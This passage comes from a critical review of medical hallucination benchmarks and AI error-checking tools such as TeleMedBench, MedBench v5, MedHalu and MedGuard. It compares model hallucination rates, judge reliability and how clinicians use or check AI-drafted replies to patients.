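Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps, choosing from 14 types, and wrote 20,288 rubric items for grading the models' replies. A panel of 60 licensed physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed them. One physician assessed each item, a second checked the assessment, and two more joined if the first two disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 then graded the replies.

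| Model | Conversations | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

The table gives the "hallucination rate", and the two approximate figures are calculated from the others. The combined rate is a poor guide to consultations because case reports make up about 70% of it. Qwen3-235B has the worst combined rate, but Llama 4 Scout did far worse than Qwen3-235B in conversations.

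In conversations, the traps that worked most often were references to invented things, such as a drug or test, and to invented sources, such as a guideline. In case reports, false statements of medical fact worked best, especially on Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout also did badly on outdated medical advice, though only 96 items in the benchmark test this.

Claude's hallucination rate of 29.1% is the share of rubric items that its replies failed, not the share of replies that contained a hallucination. Some items don't concern false statements. For example, one of the three items for the "CRHI" question requires the reply to discuss kidney function. A model that rejected the fake index but didn't discuss kidney function would fail that item and get a hallucination rate of 33% on that question because of an omission.

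Every item also contains a trap, so Lu and colleagues can't show how often a model would object to a sound conversation. A model that doubted everything would pass many of the items. Gemini, which wrote the traps, and DeepSeek, which graded the answers, were also among the six models tested. The rates are best read as a measure of how easily a model goes along with a false premise, and are weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes with ordinary patients.

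### TeleMedBench: whole consultations

In *TeleMedBench*, from November 2026, the doctor model runs a whole online consultation, asking questions, ordering tests, making referrals and writing the final note. The conversation contains no planted errors. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, plays the patient from a script of clinical facts and worries. Of the 996 cases, the main results use the 579 that come from journals and teaching materials. The other 417 are real Chinese consultations.

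Its definition of a severe hallucination requires the doctor model to firmly state a fact about the patient, such as a test result, that nothing the patient has said or sent so far supports. In one consultation, a man with a white patch on his tongue first mentions his biopsy in his fourth message. If the model had written "your biopsy was clear" in its first reply, that would have been a severe hallucination. GPT-5 looks for such statements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro must confirm each one before it counts.

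By this definition, severe hallucinations have almost disappeared, with 99% to 100% of consultations free of them for every model tested. Errors of medical knowledge, which the benchmark scores separately, were far more common for some models. The 12 tablets in the paracetamol reply would count as this kind of error, because the daily limit is not a fact about the patient.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Consultations with a misleading or harmful medical error | Acceptable clinical decisions | Characters written to the patient |
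|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (high) | under 1% | 14.7% | 4,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 0.2% | 30.2% | 7,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 2% | 33.5% | 11,700 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (high) | 8.8% | 41.6% | 16,100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (xhigh) | 24% | 30.6% | 9,300 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (high) | 54% | 43.1% | 19,100 |

MiniMax-M3.1-Flash made acceptable clinical decisions more often than any other model, yet more than half of its consultations contained a misleading or potentially harmful medical statement. GPT-6 Luna made almost no such statements, but it also wrote the least and rarely produced an acceptable plan, so a low error rate can come from saying little rather than from medical knowledge.

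The *TeleMedBench* paper points out that models that write more tend to make errors in more consultations, partly because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. But length can't be the main reason. Qwen3.8-Max wrote about twice as much as GPT-6 Astra but made errors in 44 times as many consultations, and Qwen3.8-27B wrote less than Claude Opus 5.5 but made errors in 12 times as many.

The grading is more consistent for whole models than for single consultations. When the researchers scored the same Qwen3.8-Max consultations three times, an average of 7.9% failed on medical knowledge, and this rate changed little between runs. But 12.1% of the consultations passed in some runs and failed in others, so at most about 4% can have failed all three times. At least half of the consultations that failed in a typical run therefore passed in at least one of the other two.

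The definitions also leave a gap for hallucinations about images. The rule on severe hallucinations exempts attempts to interpret a picture, and the score for visual accuracy excludes features that appear in none of the patient's images. A model might therefore lose no marks under either for describing an ulcer that isn't in the photograph.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate in the main comparison, at 23.4%. This rate does not measure hallucination, because to pass, a model has to succeed at clinical decisions, communication and use of the software in the same consultation. Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting used the software without technical errors in 97% of consultations, but its final note had an acceptable format in only 17%, and its overall pass rate was 4.0%.

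### MedBench v5: how false claims last

A single score for a consultation doesn't show whether the model dropped a false claim or kept relying on it. Ding and colleagues followed individual claims from turn to turn in part of MedBench v5, published in June 2026. They made eight versions of each of 90 cases, 720 in all. One version gave the model all the information in order. The others left out important evidence, added a contradictory statement, delayed test results until later in the conversation, or combined these changes.

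A judge model listed the claims in each reply and marked those that the information released by that point didn't support. It then counted how many of these claims came up again later and measured how much of the evidence for the final diagnosis was unsupported. The table compares the ordinary version with the one that caused the most problems, in which evidence was both missing and delayed. The first column of percentages leaves out numerical claims, which are scored separately.

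| Model and type of case | Claims without support | Unsupported claims that came up again | Final evidence without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 9% → 11% | 10% → 20% | 4% → 6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, text | 10% → 11% | 19% → 30% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 10% → 12% | 12% → 23% | 4% → 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, images | 13% → 17% | 11% → 35% | 8% → 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, images | 14% → 20% | 11% → 39% | 13% → 13% |
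| GPT-5.5, images | 5% → 12% | 5% → 33% | 3% → 7% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that poor information mainly makes false claims last longer and hardly affects how often they start. This fits the text cases well, but it fits the image cases less well because GPT-5.5's rate of unsupported claims more than doubled in them, though there were only 15 image cases. Delaying evidence may also make conversations longer, giving each false claim more chances to recur, and the measure doesn't adjust for that.

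Fewer false claims became part of the diagnosis. In the text cases, between 3% and 8% of the final evidence was unsupported, regardless of how the researchers had manipulated the information.

They attribute the persistence to the models' failure to notice contradictions and revise their diagnoses. But in the text cases with missing and delayed evidence, all three models had perfect scores for noticing contradictions and revised their diagnoses appropriately at least 94% of the time, and they still repeated many more of their unsupported claims. Few of these cases can have contained a contradiction, since nobody had added one. In seven of nine comparisons, adding a contradiction to the missing and delayed evidence lowered the share of false claims that the models repeated. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 23% to 8%. Perhaps an obvious conflict prompts a model to recheck what it has already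 written.

MedBench v5 finds that about one claim in ten lacks support even when the model has all the information, while TeleMedBench finds almost no severe hallucinations. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. MedBench v5 counts any factual claim that goes beyond the available information or conflicts with the reference answer, which can include a premature conclusion. TeleMedBench counts only invented details about the patient that the model states as fact. The MedBench v5 judge may also be unreliable. On 440 answers from other parts of the benchmark, its scores agreed only weakly with human ratings (kappa 0.32), and Ding and colleagues report no separate check of the claim tracking.

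### Judging and writing in the same model

None of CMHE, MedHallu, MedFact, MHB and TeleMedBench tests the same models on both judging doctors' replies and writing their own. Zhang and colleagues measured both abilities in the same models, but with questions about prime numbers, senators and flights.

MedBench v5 comes closest. Its MedReflect task asks models to find and fix the error in a clinical decision. Three of the models tested, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, also went through the claim-tracking on similar tasks. They scored between 96.6 and 99.7 on MedReflect, but even with all the information available, 16% to 19% of their own claims lacked support, and about a quarter of those came up again. So a near-perfect MedReflect score did not mean that a model's own claims were all supported. With only three models and such similar scores, we can't tell whether models that are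 better at finding errors also make fewer, and MedBench v5 doesn't compare the two sets of results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show the risk of comparing scores from separate studies. It flagged nearly every text in MedFact, correct or not, yet had the second-lowest hallucination rate of six models in MHB. It may be better at writing replies than at judging texts. But a tendency to object is also an advantage in MHB, because every item contains a trap that the model should object to. Gemini also wrote those traps, which may have helped it.

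Separate tests are more informative about particular facts. If a model accepts a limit of 12 paracetamol tablets because it doesn't know the right one, it can't be trusted to tell a patient the limit. Flagging the 12 is weaker evidence that it can be trusted, because the model may simply flag most replies, and even a model that knows the limit could contradict it later to stay consistent with an earlier mistake.

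Researchers could use MHB's pairs of original and altered conversations for a direct test. They could have a model write the next reply to both versions, then ask it in a new session whether the assistant's earlier message contains an error. If the model tells the chest pain patient how to rest at home, its answer in the new session would show whether it had failed to recognise the danger or could recognise it but went along with the earlier advice anyway. The original conversations would show how often the same model objects to correct advice.

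## Clinicians, patients and checking systems

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model checks replies better than the people who would otherwise read them, or how clinicians would respond to its warnings. Some studies have given people and models the same answers to judge, and others have looked at what happens when AI drafts or checks text for working clinicians.

### Experts, laypeople and models on the same answers

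*MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared medical experts, laypeople and three models on answers to health questions. Some questions come from HealthQA and MedicationQA, where most are short, such as "What are the symptoms of tonsillitis?" Others come from LiveQA, which contains real messages to the US National Library of Medicine, averaging 42 words. In one, an airport worker worried about spreading shingles asks when it is safe to go back to work.

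GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers as instructed. Some don't address the question, some contradict themselves, and some contradict medical fact. One answer states that acidic fresh fruit causes most food allergies, then recommends a diet of fresh fruit. About 74% of the 2,077 answers are meant to contain a hallucination.

Thirty experts and thirty laypeople, all recruited online in Britain, judged 500 of the answers. "Expert" means someone with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, so some may not have been practising doctors. They had two hours for 50 answers, or about two and a half minutes per answer. The models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2) date from 2023 or earlier. The table gives F1 averaged over hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers.

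| Judge | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Readers can use the published accuracy and recall to estimate how often each judge flagged each of the two kinds of answer in HealthQA, assuming the 500 answers had the same mix as the whole set.

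| Judge | Hallucinated answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 78% | 10% | 81% |
| Laypeople | 59% | 9% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 13% | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 71% | 65% | 62% |

Laypeople raised no more false alarms than experts did, but they missed about twice as many hallucinations. GPT-4 missed more than half. Llama 2 had the best accuracy of the three models, but it could hardly tell replies with hallucinations from those without. It benefited from flagging replies often, because flagging every reply would have scored about 75%.

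On LiveQA, whose questions most resemble a patient's message to a doctor, the experts flagged roughly 60% of the hallucinated answers and 44% of the sound ones, which is not much better than guessing. These percentages are rough because only about 60 of the 500 answers came from LiveQA.

Bad labels may explain some of the experts' mistakes. An answer counts as hallucinated if GPT-3.5 was prompted to write a hallucination, whether or not it did. One such answer warns somebody with a broken eardrum to be careful with hydrogen peroxide drops because they "can damage you", which is vague but hardly false. Agarwal and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between the experts and the labels, with a kappa of 0.83. But the experts' best accuracy, 81%, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.57, which is hard to reconcile with the reported figure.

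The experts' lead over GPT-4 is also weak evidence of how experts compare with the models of 2026. On MedFact and MEDEC, which tested later models, the gap between professionals and the best models was much smaller or had closed.

### Marked phrases and experts' reasons

Experts and models also marked which phrases in MedHalu were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compared the markings by edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one phrase into the other. For GPT-4, the median distance was 4.5 characters on HealthQA, 34.5 on MedicationQA and 74.5 on LiveQA. Llama 2 couldn't do the task at all.

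A small edit distance does not always mean that the model found the error. In the paracetamol reply, a model that marked the correct "two tablets" instead of the wrong "12 tablets" would have an edit distance of only three characters. The scoring also compares each expert marking only with the model's closest marking, so it does not penalize a model for marking half the answer.

The experts said they reached their verdicts using their own knowledge and sites such as UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians, and the NHS website. The models had no search tool, so access to sources may explain part of the experts' advantage.

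Agarwal and colleagues then added the experts' reasons to the models' prompts. GPT-4's averaged F1 rose by five to seven points on each collection, which they describe as a significant improvement. That seems right for MedicationQA, where GPT-4 flagged 59% of the hallucinated answers, up from about 45%, with no more false alarms. On HealthQA, however, the share of hallucinated answers it flagged rose from 47% to nearly all, while the share of sound answers it flagged rose from 13% to about 73%. There, the reasons seem mainly to have led GPT-4 to flag more answers, whether hallucinated or sound.

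Experts can also disagree about what is wrong. In a study of medical hallucination by Kim and colleagues, seven annotators with medical degrees or advanced clinical training reviewed what five models wrote about 20 published cases. Their agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on the risk to the patient, on an index where 1 means identical labels.

Three annotators read the same GPT-4o timeline of one patient's illness. One objected that it left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another said it ignored the timing of two visits to a doctor, and the third said it put some findings at the wrong point. All three could be right, so a test that used one annotator's list as the answer key would penalise a model for finding what the other two found.

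### Checking drafts before doctors send them

Many American patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure messaging system attached to their medical record. Some hospitals have a language model draft the reply, which a clinician can edit, send or discard. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for these drafts built at Stanford by a different group from the one behind MedHal-Loc. The data are closer to a doctor's reply than those in most benchmarks, because the patients, the drafts and the clinicians' final answers are all real.

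Physicians and researchers first drafted a list of 37 error codes for things that can go wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini then applied the list to 1,000 messages and proposed 13 more codes where none fitted. A physician reorganised the result into 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication, privacy, accessibility, and bias. The list is much broader than a definition of hallucination, since a draft can fail for giving the wrong standard of care, greeting the patient by the wrong name, or being too short.

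The checker works in two stages:

1. A model reads the patient's message, the draft and details from the medical record. It decides whether the draft contains an error and, if so, writes a summary and an explanation.
2. If there is an error, the model receives the definitions of all the codes. It returns the ones that apply, each with a confidence score and a justification.

In the enhanced version, the model also receives up to five similar messages from the archive, with the clinicians' replies. The search gives priority to messages sent to the same doctor and department. These examples show how the clinic usually handles such a request, which a medical textbook would not cover.

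A physician labelled the errors in 100 drafts, 50 of which were chosen because an automated check had flagged them. The table compares the two versions with those labels.

| Measure | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged (the physician flagged 57) | 43 | 36 |
| Drafts with exactly the same codes as the physician's | 33 | 50 |
| Recall on individual codes | 29% | 58% |
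| Precision on individual codes | 23% | 44% |
| F1 on individual codes | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Adding past replies roughly doubled the checker's recall and precision, whereas only making it more cautious would have raised one and lowered the other. The final scores were still modest. The enhanced version flagged 36 drafts and the physician flagged 57, so it missed at least 21 faulty drafts. The physician had not assigned more than half of the codes that it assigned.

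The agreement of 50% is only 7 percentage points higher than a program would reach by never flagging anything. Two empty lists count as a match, and the physician found nothing wrong with 43 of the drafts, so such a program would have agreed with the physician 43% of the time. The version without past replies agreed less often than that.

Some of the improvement may come from how the archive was built. It contains the threads that the test messages came from, and the paper does not describe any step that stops a message from retrieving itself. If a message did retrieve itself, the checker would have been given the reply that the clinician actually sent.

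The physician and the enhanced checker also found different kinds of problems. The physician found problems of clinical reasoning in 54 drafts and of communication in 16, while the checker found them in 36 and 32. The checker often flagged clear instructions as ambiguous, and models also over-flag on MedFact. It also missed breaches of the clinic's own procedures, some of which are unwritten.

Chen and colleagues compared only the codes, so the study doesn't show whether the first stage's written explanations were right. A code is also less useful than a location, because a doctor who reads "Incorrect clinical guideline" knows what kind of mistake to look for, but not that the mistake is the number 12.

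### Which drafts clinicians use

Real errors seem far more common in these drafts than the 1% assumed in earlier examples, even if the physician's 57% is inflated by a sample weighted towards flagged drafts and a very broad list of errors. This makes false alarms a smaller problem than in those examples and missed errors a larger one.

Clinicians already filter out most of the faulty drafts. Across 1,570 messages, the enhanced checker flagged 307 drafts and assigned 1,025 error codes. But clinicians had used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts, and 989 of the error codes were for drafts they had discarded. Warnings about drafts that clinicians will discard anyway are of little use. A hospital could avoid most of them by running the checker only when a clinician starts to use a draft, or on the final reply.

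The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors by the checker's count, compared with 0.69 for the others. Clinicians evidently avoided drafts with incomplete answers or another patient's data. Chen and colleagues add that subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts they used. That is plausible, but the largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages among 132. These counts also come from the checker, which is weakest on clinical reasoning.

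Clinicians' use of AI-drafted replies varies a lot between hospitals. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study of 919 messages from 100 clinicians, found that they started from the draft 58% of the time. Only 227 of the final messages, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. In one example, the draft told a patient recovering from norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks after the virus and explained what would happen if the result was high.

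*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that clinicians in real-world pilots also used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't consistently save time, though many clinicians felt their workload was lighter.

Clinicians may edit a drafted reply heavily and still miss the errors that matter. A doctor might rewrite the greeting and shorten the advice but leave a wrong dose unchanged. The evidence from medical notes is mixed. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what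 is missing. A doctor reading a drafted reply may have nothing to compare it with, unlike someone correcting a transcript, who can check it against what was said.

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies that contained planted errors, so the errors they missed can be counted. This isn't possible with archived messages, because nobody knows how many errors they contain. Chen and colleagues cite the simulation when they argue that relying on clinicians' oversight doesn't prevent harm in real time. The same design could test an error-checking system, by showing its warnings to half of the doctors and comparing the replies each group sends.

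### Warnings during a visit

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, has added an error checker to ordinary visits. Its medical record system already used fixed decision trees to give reminders for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that in February 2024 Penda added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician asked it to. The paper studies a later version that warns clinicians of possible errors during the visit.

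The change matters because a checker that runs only on request produces few unwanted alarms but also misses the errors that nobody suspects. A doctor who is mistakenly sure that the paracetamol limit is 12 tablets has no reason to request a check. Automatic warnings can reach that doctor, but they also interrupt all the other doctors.

Penda rated the first version's feedback from 1 to 5. The top score was for advice that was relevant, comprehensive, suited to local conditions and possible to act on. A score of 1 meant actively harmful advice, such as encouraging an unnecessary test or suggesting a treatment that was wrong or unsuitable locally. Penda saw some improvements in care after clinicians received feedback.

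This scale treats false alarms as potentially harmful to patients. A benchmark counts all false alarms equally, but their effects in a clinic vary. A mistaken objection to the four-hour gap between paracetamol doses might waste a minute, while one that leads to an unnecessary scan costs the patient money and may lead to further tests. How many alarms clinicians will accept probably depends on what they have to do in response to each one.

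### Naming the offending statement

MedGuard, the model in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, must identify the statement, action or omission at fault when it rejects a reply. In one example, a reply says that patients with severe symptomatic aortic stenosis can have an exercise stress test "with close monitoring". The 4-billion-parameter model that MedGuard started from called the reply safe and evidence-based. MedGuard rejected it and quoted the claim that the test "can still be performed" in these patients.

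The error depends on a single word indicating whether the patient has symptoms. American guidance advises against exercise testing when severe aortic stenosis causes symptoms, but considers it reasonable for some patients without them.

The example shows what MedGuard can do but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. Its developers chose the three cases in this comparison, and MedGuard got all three right while the starting model got them wrong. In two other examples, one about a prescription for high cholesterol that nobody had diagnosed, MedGuard cites the numbered rule that the text breaks. The developers had supplied the rules in the prompt for these examples, and without them the verdict was "safe".

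The report also gives scores for locating errors. One of the specialist models used to train MedGuard marks the sentence that is wrong, or the place where a missing warning belongs. In 77.4% of cases from MEDEC's exam texts, the largest version of this model correctly judged whether there was an error and, if there was, identified the sentence containing it. The general model it was built from scored 50.9%. The better of MEDEC's two doctors did about as well as the specialist model on such texts.

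Most of this gain came from training on similar questions. A version trained only on the annotated examples from MEDEC and MedErrBench reached 76.4%, while the finished MedGuard model, which combines several skills, scored 74.0%. The developers also found that 82.3% of the errors in their training material were in the last third of the text, so a model could learn to favor that part. They added examples with errors elsewhere, but we can't tell from the MEDEC score whether the model still relies on position.

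During training, the specialist for detecting hallucinations sometimes found the relevant evidence, explained it sensibly and then gave the wrong verdict. For the location specialist, the developers added a penalty for calling a text safe while marking one of its sentences as wrong, a contradiction that would leave a doctor unsure which part to believe.

Three language models graded the reasons that another specialist model, which applies rules, gave for its verdicts. They checked whether each reason supported the verdict, engaged with what the reply said and avoided inventing claims about the reply. The specialist's largest version scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for the untrained model with the same rules. The grading criteria leave most of the medical content unchecked. If a reply allows 12 tablets, the reason "The reply allows 12 tablets, but the limit is 10" could get full marks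 even if the limit is not 10.

A separate test of the specialist that searches for evidence is more informative. The largest version cited only sources it had retrieved, but only 64% to 75% of its answers, depending on which model graded them, used the evidence consistently and had enough support from it. A doctor who checked only that the cited source existed would have missed the problems in the rest.

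MedGuard's own results also vary by subject. The largest version's F1 was 92.8% on safety problems in general health conversations, 63.1% on drugs that are unsuitable for a particular patient, and 59.1% on drug interactions. Its developers say it is already in use in selected medical settings, but they do not report how clinicians there respond to its warnings. In the workflow they describe for the location specialist, the model that wrote the reply receives the explanation and revises the reply, so a doctor may never see the explanation.

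### What professionals say they do

Between September and December 2024, Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 professionals about their use of AI. Only 23 were physicians, and most of the others were medical researchers (29) or data scientists (15), so the results don't describe clinical practice in particular.

Forty of the 75 people used AI tools every day. Thirty had high trust in the output, 25 moderate and 12 low. Thirty-seven said they had encountered hallucinations. These came up most often in literature reviews, with 38 mentions, followed by diagnosis with 15, treatment recommendations with 13 and communication with patients with 5.

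The most common response was to check another source, which 51 people said they did. Twelve consulted a colleague, 11 ignored the faulty output and 11 stopped using the tool. Most respondents rated the effect of hallucinations on their work as low or moderate, and only seven rated it as high or very high.

These answers cover only the hallucinations that people noticed. Someone who accepted a false dose without checking it would report no problem, and might also report high trust. MedHalu gives some idea of how many hallucinations people miss, since its experts missed about a fifth of those in HealthQA even though they were looking for them.

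The habit of checking sources suggests that explanations that name a fact could help, but neither the survey nor the Stanford study compared clinicians who saw an explanation with clinicians who saw only a warning. A fluent but mistaken explanation could also persuade a doctor to change correct advice. To measure that risk, a study would need to show doctors warnings about correct replies as well as wrong ones, and record what they finally sent.
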